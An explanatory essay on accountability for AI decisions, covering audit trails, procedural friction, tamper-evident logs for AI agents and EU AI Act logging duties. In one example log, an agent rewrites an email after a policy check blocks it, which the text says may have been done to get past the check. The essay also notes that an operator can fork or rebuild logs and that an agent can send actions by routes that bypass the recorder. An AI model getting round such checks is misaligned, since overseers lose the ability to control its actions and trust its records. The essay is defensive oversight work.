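# Audit trails and accountability for AI decisions: logs, alerts to oversight bodies and procedural friction

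## What makes a decision accountable

Accountability for AI decisions means that a person or organisation has to answer for what an AI system decided, recommended or did. Public agencies and companies use such systems to sort claims, flag risks and draft summaries. Some also let AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only producing text, carry out long tasks by themselves. Three common means of keeping someone answerable, all older than AI, are audit trails, automatic alerts and procedural friction. An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which a later reviewer can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. An automatic alert brings a case to somebody with the power to intervene. Procedural friction is a step, such as a written reason or a second signature, added to make an action slower or harder.

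The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a program called Automated Decision Support to help process compensation claims for injuries connected to military service. The program collects a claimant's records, scans them for keywords and data points, writes a summary, and orders a further medical examination if the evidence seems insufficient. A human rater then consults the summary when deciding the claim. *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, describes a case in which the VA refused a claim for asthma without giving the veteran an asthma examination. In 2025 the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between the automated summary and the veteran's service treatment records, ruled that the VA had failed in its legal duty to help the veteran gather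 evidence, and sent the claim back. The Beam calls the program automation, not AI, but a reviewer would have to compare the summary with the records in the same way if an AI system had written it.

Someone investigating that refusal a year later would need to reconstruct the case. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, lists the records this requires: a timestamped trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits; a record of the system then in force, including its version, instructions and settings; the inputs that materially shaped the outcome, with their origin; and the name of the person responsible for review. For the asthma claim, these would include the summary as the rater saw it, the version of the program that wrote it, the service records it was based on and the rater's name. Bouzoukas imagines a firm that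 can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart but has no record of why it gave one customer's complaint a low priority. An inquiry into that complaint would have to rely on the firm's own account.

The file also needs the grounds for the decision. Amadeus Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but not a record of which rule somebody applied, to what material, and with what limits. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, re-derive it (or learn why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes also wants the deciding authority to write the record when it decides, because a reader cannot tell a later explanation from a rationalisation.

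The VA's published figures do not separate machine errors from human ones, so nobody can use them to settle whether the program is to blame for the rise in errors and returned decisions. The Beam reports that the department counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%. Some employees and lawyers blame the program. The VA says there is no evidence for that and points to a fourfold rise in appeals, which would increase the total number of errors but not, by itself, the share of decisions sent back.

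### A chain of five links

Even a perfect record of a decision doesn't determine who reads it or what happens next. Much later work uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In his narrow sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

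The definition requires the actor to be under an obligation, formal or informal, and not free to choose what account to give. Accountability also differs from merely providing information because sanctions are possible, even if nobody imposes them. Bovens nevertheless prefers the word "consequences", because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress, and because the pressure may come from somebody else, such as a parliament acting on an auditor's findings. Blocking or amending a decision also counts as a consequence. Transparency alone is not accountability, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it.

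Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind, which a parliament can summon. When software has done part of the work, the explanation rests on records, and the definition stretches into a chain:

1. Someone, or some system, records the event.
2. The record stays intact.
3. Someone independent reads it.
4. That reader can act: ask questions, pass judgment, or escalate the case to a person with more authority.
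5. A consequence follows.

The chain is stricter than Bovens's definition, which accepts an actor's own superior as a forum and requires only the possibility of a consequence. The chain adds two tests: whether the reader is independent and whether a consequence ever follows. Both are included because an organisation can satisfy the definition on paper with a reviewer who never finds anything.

Accountability worked in the asthma case because the summary and the service records both survived, and an appeals judge compared them and used the power to reopen the claim. But the judge reviewed the records only because the veteran appealed. The VA tracks errors of this kind only when a veteran appeals, and many never do.

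An audit trail can also fail without anybody deleting anything. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended some people's benefits when it fell behind with its paperwork. According to the Otago Daily Times article *Another bungle over benefits*, the ministry could not say how many people had lost payments, or for how long, because the information was in individual client files. Every file may have been in order, but nobody could compile the information across them.

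An intact record can still be false. Brandes ran mechanical checks on decision records and found that a false record passes all of them, so establishing the truth requires evidence from outside the record. He cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records or falsifying them. A log can also be incomplete if the party under scrutiny chooses what goes in. Completeness, meaning that the log contains every event it should, belongs to the first link, and protecting the log against later changes does not ensure it.

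### Audit trail, monitoring and audit

The word "audit" covers several activities that support different parts of accountability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical facts (data, versions, configurations, tests) to organisational ones (owners, approvals, waivers). "Tamper-evident" means that a reviewer can detect changes to the record, although people may still be able to make them. The paper contrasts audit trails with model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. A model card describes the model at one point in time, usually a release, so it cannot show who changed a setting later.

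Monitoring means watching the records, or the system itself, as events come in and raising an alert when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats logging and monitoring as separate jobs for AI agents. The developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning. The organisation that deploys the agent protects the logs and monitors them, using alerts to help it respond to incidents.

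An audit is an evaluation against a standard. An auditor can use a trail or work without one, by giving the system test cases and studying the answers. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) stresses that audits do not ensure accountability, because they produce information that forums then have to understand and use. The value of that information depends on the auditor's access and independence. When a product team examines its own system, he prefers to call this "evaluation" or "assurance".

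For the VA's program, a trail would show which version summarised the asthma claim and which documents it used. Monitoring would pick up a jump in returned claims at one regional office. An audit would sample asthma files and count how often the summary left out relevant evidence. The VA could do any one of these well and neglect the others.

### Where friction sits

Audit trails and audits mostly help people review a decision afterwards, while procedural friction applies before the action is taken. Bovens regards accountability as retrospective by nature, though he notes that it also serves prevention. Requiring a reason partly serves both purposes, because it slows the action down and leaves a statement that a reviewer can later test against the facts.

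Procedural friction can be added at different points. It can apply to using a system, as when a police officer must enter a case number and a reason before searching a database. It can apply to acting on an output, as when a second official must sign before an agency stops a payment that software has flagged. It can also apply to departing from an output, as when a rater who disagrees with the software must write a justification, while a colleague who agrees just clicks "accept".

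Procedural friction that makes it harder to reject the software's advice can defeat the purpose of other kinds of friction. A second signature is meant to make someone examine the advice closely before anyone acts on it. But if an official must write a paragraph to reject the advice and needs no explanation to accept it, a busy one has a reason to accept it whatever the examination found. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, also makes acceptance more likely. Likewise, an officer who wrote a careful reason for running a search may find it easiest to follow whatever the search returned.

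There is still a good case for recording overrides, where a person decides against the system's recommendation. An unexplained override can hide favouritism as easily as sound judgment. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a format for decision records that includes a "human override record", intended as evidence of independent human judgment. The paper presents a design and has no measurements of how officials behave under it. The obvious way to avoid a bias towards agreeing with the system is to ask for a one-sentence explanation whichever way the person decides, and to log agreement too. In a hypothetical case about software that drafts doctors' notes, Ojewale and colleagues want reviewers to see how often clinicians accepted its suggestions with minimal edits.

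Procedural friction can also come too late. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects welfare claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, staff make every decision on the selected cases, but some of the selection criteria stay confidential. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The human decision comes at the end of the review, when a claimant whose payments were correct has already gone through an intrusive process because of the selection.

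### Three positions on records and procedure

Researchers disagree about what these tools achieve. One view is that accountability requires records. Ojewale and colleagues argue that after a harm, organisations often cannot establish which version of a model was live, who approved it or why someone changed it. In their example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the facts the bank needs are scattered across configuration files and email threads. Brandes observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

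The claim is only that accountability requires internal records, so the existence of unread logs would not refute it. Cases in which forums held an organisation to account without its internal records would count against it, and there are some partial ones. Ojewale and colleagues themselves credit outside audits and investigative reporting with exposing discriminatory AI systems, despite limited visibility into internal processes and logs. Outsiders can evidently show that a system does harm, but it is harder for them to find out who approved it, and this is where the case for records is strongest.

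A second view holds that procedural steps restrain power. An official who must give reasons before acting has fixed the grounds on which others will judge the act. Brandes recounts that the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked at the time, and treat reasons supplied afterwards with suspicion. Requiring steps before an action also protects the people it affects. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), which The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* contrasts with today's automated refusals, the Court required notice and a hearing before the government cuts off welfare benefits. A later hearing would be little help to someone who could not pay the rent in the meantime. A procedure that requires several people also gives each of them a chance to refuse.

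If this view is right, adding the step should reduce improper acts more than justified ones. The view would be doubtful if officials entered the same two words in every reason field and acted as before, or if the people who most need restraint could avoid the form.

Sceptics argue that procedure can replace accountability with its appearance. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the classic case in *The Audit Society* (1999). He argued that political demands for accountability had created expectations that auditing could not meet, and that audits often have dysfunctional effects on the organisations audited. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) explains how this happens. Staff first turn their actions into simple, standardised traces, such as entries in a checklist. The organisation then combines these traces into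 reports and rankings. Each trace redescribes an action for an institutional purpose, so it is never simply "what happened". With repetition, even people who know how much the resulting account leaves out come to treat it as the facts of their performance. Data collection becomes an end in itself, and its connection with the original goal grows uncertain.

The VA offers a possible illustration. The Beam reports that in April 2026 a senior official told Congress that accuracy was close to 94%, the highest in two years. Her metric scored each medical condition in a sample that mixed approved and refused claims. Meanwhile, the share of decisions sent back on higher-level review had risen to 35%. Both numbers can be correct, and which one counts as "accuracy" depends on what the department chose to trace.

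In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley raises a related doubt about the formal legal procedures that a US agency must complete before it can act. Lawyers defend these procedures as a source of legitimacy and as protection against capture, the undue influence of small organised groups over an agency. Bagley replies that the same groups are best able to use the procedures, because doing so takes time, attention and money. He adds that bad decisions more often result from poor leadership, thin resources or badly trained staff than from skipped procedures. His central example is the attempt to define which waters the Clean Water Act covers. The agencies answered more than a million comments and reviewed 1,200 scientific studies, but litigation still left roughly half the states under the new rule and half under older ones.

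Not all of Bagley's evidence applies to the control of AI decisions. He notes that the Federal Reserve faces few procedural constraints and that 63% of Americans view it favourably, but popularity is weak evidence that an institution uses its power properly. Most of his examples concern agencies that make general rules, and he accepts that formal procedure may do more good where an individual's rights are at issue, as in a benefit claim or a police search. He judges particular procedures by their effects at particular agencies, and it is fair to judge any log or reason field the same way. Power also concedes that an audit trail can make a value such as fairness visible inside an organisation where it otherwise would not be.

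The sceptics' case would weaken if reviewers regularly found misuse in the records, someone lost access or a job as a result, and misuse then declined. It gets stronger when an organisation has completed all its forms but can't show that any of them changed anything.

### Why some of the cases involve no AI

This kind of evidence is scarce for AI systems. Ojewale and colleagues show that their audit trail can be built in software and argue for it with hypothetical incidents. Brandes tested his checks mainly on synthetic records and does not claim that such records improve decisions. Banks, police forces and intelligence agencies, by contrast, have worked with alerts, compulsory reasons and search logs long enough that outsiders can sometimes count what reviewers read and what followed.

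Their results carry over to AI only in part. An agent can take more actions in an hour than a reviewer can read in a week, so a rule that works for a few hundred searches may fail because of volume alone. Sanctions also differ. An investigator who finds a false reason in a search log can question and discipline the employee who typed it. An AI agent can't be disciplined in a comparable way, so the consequences have to fall on whoever built, deployed or approved it.

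## Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

An AI agent can take thousands of actions in a day, and often the company that runs it keeps the only record of them. If an action causes harm, the company has a reason to alter the record and the access to do so. Cryptography can make the alteration detectable if someone outside the company holds some of the evidence.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email on behalf of a member of staff. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. A simplified log of the case might have eight entries:

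1. The session starts.
2. The agent reads a customer's record.
3. A policy check blocks the agent's first draft of the email.
4. The agent rewrites the email.
5. A manager approves the new version.
6. The agent sends it.
7. The mail server confirms delivery.
8. The session ends.

Entry 3 is awkward for the company because the agent may have reworded the email to get past the check, though entry 5 helps by recording that a human approved the final text.

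### Hashes, chains and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who saved a record's hash last month can hash the record again today to see whether it has changed. Before hashing a record, the software has to put it in an agreed format, because reordering the fields would change the hash.

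In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, so entry 4 holds the hash of entry 3. If the company changes "blocks" to "allows" in entry 3, that entry's hash changes but entry 4 still holds the old one, and anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch. The company can put the new hash into entry 4, but then entry 4 no longer matches the hash in entry 5, and the repairs have to continue through entry 8. After these five repairs, the chain is consistent again and contains no trace of the original wording.

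These repairs take little computing time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for agents that took a median of about 48 microseconds to format, hash and chain one event on a single Apple computer. At that speed a company could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about a minute.

A digital signature stops some people from doing this. The signer uses a private key to produce a value that anybody can check with the matching public key but nobody can produce without the private one. If the recorder signs every entry, an intruder who reaches the stored log but not the key can't rebuild the chain. But the company has the key, so it can still rebuild the chain and sign entries 3 to 8 again.

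### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Checking a chain from end to end takes every record in it. A Merkle tree lets someone check a single record with far less material. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains, called the root:

```
                     root
            /                  \
        h1234                  h5678
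       /     \                /     \
    h12       h34          h56       h78
   /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
  h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose the manager wants to prove to a court that the approval in entry 5 was in the log, and the court already has the root. Besides the entry itself, the court needs three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. It then does the following:

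1. It hashes entry 5 to get h5.
2. It hashes h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. It hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. It hashes h5678 with h1234 and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 5 was in the log in exactly that form, and the court has not had to see the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of eight entries needs three hashes and a log of a million needs about 20. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

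Altering entry 3 would change h3, h34, h1234 and the root. But a company that controls the whole tree can recompute all four, just as it can repair the chain.

### Why outsiders need earlier hashes

The company loses that freedom once an outsider holds an earlier hash. Suppose it sent h1234 to its auditor after entry 4, when h1234 was the root of the whole log. After entry 8 it sends the new root and h5678. The auditor hashes h1234 with h5678 and gets the new root, which shows that the company has added entries without changing the first four. If the company had altered entry 3 in the meantime, it could not find a value that would produce the new root when hashed with h1234. Engineers call this a consistency proof, a term defined in *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

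Outside copies also protect against a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different person. Both versions are internally valid, so neither person can find a fault in the one they have. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this along with simpler forms of tampering, making each change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. They then counted how often their checks caught it:

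| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With roots published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the last event, which has no successor to hold its hash. The Merkle tree caught these changes because it had already recorded that hash. But the 100% figures in the middle column apply to an attacker who changes an entry and leaves the stored tree alone. In the fork test, which is closer to an operator rebuilding everything, neither the chain nor the tree caught anything until the researchers compared the roots with published ones.

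Anchoring means publishing a hash where the operator can't change it. The operator can send the hash to a timestamping authority, submit it to a public log run by someone else, or write it to a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. They concede that a timestamping authority or public log may be simpler and cheaper when an auditor is already in place, and that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. They did not build the alternatives for comparison.

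Their system groups events into batches and publishes one 32-byte root per batch, which also incorporates the previous root. With 100 events to a batch, they projected a cost of \$2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and \$6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At one event per second, batches of this size leave the latest 100 seconds of the log open to rewriting. Smaller batches shorten that window but cost more. An operator can also deliberately delay publication, so someone has to check that the roots arrive on time. The published root contains no events, so if the operator loses the log, the root can prove only that the log existed.

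### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

The web has used this arrangement for years. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority signs a statement that a particular key belongs to the site. If the authority issues the bank's certificate to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to including the certificate.

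According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen such a timestamp can later demand a proof of inclusion, and failure to provide one is evidence that the log is misbehaving. Anyone may also monitor the logs for certificates that look wrong. An earlier IETF draft explains how outsiders can compare roots and ask for consistency proofs to catch a log that shows different contents to different people. Nobody has to trust the log's operator as long as some people run these checks.

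In 2025 that last condition failed at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company that itself runs certificate logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025 an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up website addresses. Cloudflare wrote in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it learned of them from outsiders, through its vulnerability reporting programme and a Certificate Transparency mailing list, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. "We failed three times," the company admitted in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, it filtered alerts too poorly for staff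 to keep up with them manually, and because of the noise it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare had good reason to check the public system and the expertise to do it, but the problem still lasted about a year and a half. Outsiders were able to find it because the system was open to anyone. An agent's log usually contains customer data and business secrets, so few outsiders will see it, and the operator has to arrange for someone to read it.

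A missing log entry is also easier to notice for a certificate than for most agent actions. A certificate is useful only when its owner shows it to a browser, which can then ask for the timestamp. The recipient of an agent's email gets no comparable receipt and cannot tell that the log entry is missing.

### What an agent's log has to contain

A perfectly protected log can be useless if it lacks the facts an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach. It names an action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part requires something different of the log, which gives their five dimensions of auditability:

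| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the log of the email could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a database query but not which data came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out the blocked first draft |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not whoever assigned the task |
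| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

The paper measures action recoverability by coverage, which is whether an action appears in the log, and fidelity, which is how much of the required detail survives. A log that mentions all 100 of an agent's database queries but keeps only half of the required details would score 100% on coverage and 50% on fidelity. Lifecycle coverage is harder to measure because a log may show no blocked attempts either when none occurred or when the software failed to record them. The paper suggests explicit markers for the start and end of each phase but leaves the problem open.

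Evidence integrity has four levels:

- **Level 0:** people can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** the system only allows additions, but no hashes bind the entries together.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let a third party verify the entries without relying on the original system.

The scale does not account for an operator who holds the signing key and produces two different level 3 logs. The fork test shows that nobody would notice this without a published root. An auditor should therefore ask who holds the key and where earlier hashes are kept, as well as which level a system reaches.

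The paper's most practical result concerns rules that a computer can check, such as "sending an email requires prior approval". A check can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains it, the check is always inconclusive. Suppose the company's software records every email's sender, recipient, text and time but has no field for approvals. The company could log ten million emails and never establish whether a manager approved any of them. A rule against sending health data outside the company also can't be checked if no entry records what kind of data the agent read.

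Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it means that anyone who buys or regulates an agent has to write the rules before choosing the log's fields, because nobody can add a missing field to past entries. The result doesn't extend to rules that need judgment, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. The paper also leaves each deployment to set its own thresholds for how complete a log has to be, and gives no guidance on setting them.

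### The evidence for auditable agents

Nian and colleagues support their case with three separate studies, all using tools that they had developed themselves.

To assess how ready current agents are, the researchers used an automated scan of the code of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, two agents that write software. The scan produced 617 security findings. It classed 269 as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence category. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These are security flaws, not gaps in logging. The researchers plausibly argue that a system with unvalidated inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they did not inspect what any of the six projects logs, and they examined no commercial products. The scan therefore gives little indication of how many agents an auditor could audit.

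The program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed and chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice. The delay includes checking the rules and sending data between programs, so it is far longer than the 48 microseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for recording alone. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call but only part of the chain of people and agents behind the request.

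The third study examined what an investigator can recover when the logs are missing. Its method plants a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can later use to estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text units correctly. With all the agents' identifiers removed, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%, which is too low to assign blame, although the comparison methods managed at most about 4%. The method works only if the operator planted the pattern in advance, and it cannot repair an altered record or show whether an agent broke a rule.

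The studies make a good case that the overhead of keeping signed records doesn't justify going without them. They don't show that the whole scheme works, because nobody has yet audited a deployed agent with known violations and reached a verdict.

### Approvals, waivers and the moment of recording

A log of tool calls begins when the agent starts work, so it misses the earlier decision to give the agent access to customer records and email. An investigator will want to know who made that decision. The audit trails that Ojewale and colleagues propose would include such decisions, recorded as approvals, waivers and attestations (formal statements that a condition has been met), with the reasons for each and its scope. In their bank example, the log would show that a committee approved the underlying model and the data used to adapt it, and whether anyone authorised an emergency change. In their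 clinical example, doctors first use note-drafting software in a small trial, and the hospital later extends its use. The record should include the risk assessment behind that extension, because a tool that was safe enough for a few early users may not be safe for everyone.

Waivers deserve particular attention because they show that somebody knew of a rule and decided to set it aside, whereas approvals often follow a standard form. Without a record of the waiver, a reviewer might mistake a deliberate exception for an accidental lapse.

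Nian and colleagues point out that this scheme covers a model's training, release and monitoring, but not an agent's individual actions, retries and delegations. If an agent sends an email, for example, its log might show that it sent the message after a retry, while the organisation's log would show who allowed it to send messages.

The Agent Flight Recorder covers the agent's side in more detail. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the documents and earlier outputs the agent had used, the code versions, and the agent that delegated the task. Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one lets a reviewer see whether they differ. The designers also want to keep the prompt shown to the approver, because a manager who saw only a one-line summary of an email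 approved less than one who read the email.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched logs from a simulated attack for the one relevant safety check. A keyword search of an ordinary text log returned 79 matches, while a search of the structured fields returned only the right one. They chose both the incident and the questions, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real investigations.

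It also matters when software writes the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format in which a record of a refused action must exist before the action would have run. An entry written afterwards can show what happened, but not that a check could have stopped the action. For high-risk systems, the format requires two linked records, one of the authorisation and one of the result, for each action that changes something outside the agent. The first version of the proposal, from March 2026, had no such rule, so a company could have followed it fully without showing that its checks ever stopped anything.

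In more trusted deployments, Sharif also wants a component independent of the agent, such as a gateway that carries its traffic, to write the records. In another IETF draft, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge its own trail. This doesn't protect against a company that runs both the agent and the platform.

Neither document is an agreed standard. Sharif's is an individual draft, meaning one person's proposal. Its second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The IETF's status page for the first version listed no stream, the route by which the IETF would take a document towards publication. A supplier that advertises "compliance" with the draft is therefore claiming to follow a work in progress. Sharif wrote it partly to fit the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, but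 its status does not make it an official way to meet them.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The email log contains a customer's data, and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Deleting entry 2 from a hash chain would break the link to entry 3, just as tampering would. Keeping everything forever would preserve the chain but override the customer's rights and leave a growing store of sensitive data that somebody could steal.

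The usual remedy is to keep only hashes permanently and store the contents somewhere the company can delete them. Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and records their hashes instead. If an entry must still be deleted, the company replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's identifier, time and link to its predecessor, and gives the reason for deletion. The next entry still contains the original entry's hash, which doesn't match the tombstone's, so the tombstone also stores the original hash and checking software accepts the mismatch.

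The chain protects the deleted entry's hash but not the tombstone's text, so somebody could later change the stated reason for the deletion without breaking any link. A company could also falsely cite an erasure request to delete an embarrassing entry. To guard against that, an auditor would have to compare the tombstones with the erasure requests the company received.

The Agent Flight Recorder allows data to be erased without breaking the chain. Its permanent records contain hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time, while the contents are encrypted and stored elsewhere. To erase an item, the operator destroys its decryption key. But the software derives the keys for all events in a batch from one shared key, so deleting a single event's key doesn't erase the event while the shared key still exists. To erase one event from a batch of 100, the operator has to make separate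 arrangements for the other 99. The shared key is also a risk in an investigation, because an authority that obtains it can read the entire batch, not only the events it asked about.

Hashes may still count as personal data. Sharif writes that a hash can't be reversed, but also tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form". Following that instruction is safer, because anyone with the hash of a date of birth alone can hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and find the match. Adding a long random value before hashing, and destroying that value when the data must be erased, prevents this guessing. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

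Storing only hashes also makes accountability harder. If the log holds just the hash of the email, an auditor can't tell from it whether the email disclosed customer data, so the compliance check fails. The company therefore has to keep the contents long enough for a complaint to arrive. After the company deletes them, the hash is useful only to someone who has a copy. A recipient who saved the email could still prove that it was the one the agent sent.

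### What cryptography cannot establish

Every technique described so far protects an entry only after it is written. If the software records that a manager approved an email when nobody did, the false entry still has a valid hash, signature and Merkle proof. Brandes found this limit with his false decision records. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action with their own key, so that the company's software can't invent an approval. Even then, the signature shows only that somebody used the manager's key, not that the manager read the email. If an intruder takes over the computer that writes the log, new entries can't be trusted, although earlier ones keep their protection. The best way to check whether an entry is true is to compare it with records outside the operator's control, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

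Cryptography also can't show that the log is complete. If the agent sends a second email through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it and no broken link to reveal the omission. The Agent Flight Recorder paper states that completeness is not one of its goals. It suggests running the recorder inside specially protected hardware, which would make it harder to bypass and could prove to outsiders that the approved software was in use, but the designers have not built this. Commercial products have the same problem. Microsoft's Purview service keeps an audit log of interactions with its Copilot assistant, but a reviewer can use that log to identify every file Copilot read only if the software produced an entry for each one.

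Logs can lose entries by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a preprint on a system that polices agents' actions, reports that the log lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Making the processes take turns prevented the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. A reviewer can look for such losses by comparing the log with a second system's own count, if one exists. If the mail server sent 1,000 messages for the agent and the log contains 950, something went wrong, even if the hashes are valid.

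Finally, a log can't establish why a model acted as it did. Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of that text. The hash can prove that the text existed when the agent sent the email, but not that the reasoning led to the email, since a model may produce a plausible explanation that omits what influenced it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out, partly because its form varies between models and some providers may prohibit customers from logging it. To test a suspected cause, an investigator would have to run the same model again with one thing changed, such as a document it had read, and see whether it still sent the email. The company must therefore have kept the document and a working copy of the model version, not just their hashes.

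## European logging duties and the public record of moderation decisions

Few companies will keep detailed records of an AI system's work for long unless they have to. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, will require some of them to keep at least the logs. The requirement covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as hiring, policing and border control. The Act divides responsibility for logging between the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

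The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law's preamble attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and member states that had been slow to set up their authorities.

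Many systems will be exempt for longer. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A supplier could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without the logging duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software changes often, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, but a supplier that updates its model every month will have to judge which updates count as significant.

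### What a hiring system has to record

Suppose an Austrian company sells software that scores job applications, and a French retailer uses it to decide whom to interview. The company launched the product in January 2028, so the duties apply. On 3 March 2028 the software gives a low score to a woman who spent four years caring for a child, and a recruiter rejects her.

*Article 12* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires the software to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of its product after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. For a hiring system, the article adds no other requirements and doesn't list any fields that the logs must contain.

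A useful log entry for the rejected applicant would record the time, an identifier for her application, the software version, the score and what the recruiter did next. The version is easy to justify because nobody can identify a modification without it. The score probably follows from the duty to monitor. The case for recording the recruiter's actions is much less certain. If the log doesn't show whether he opened the application before rejecting it, an investigator can't tell whether he considered her case or only acted on the score. Nian and colleagues proved for agents that a missing field leaves such a check permanently inconclusive.

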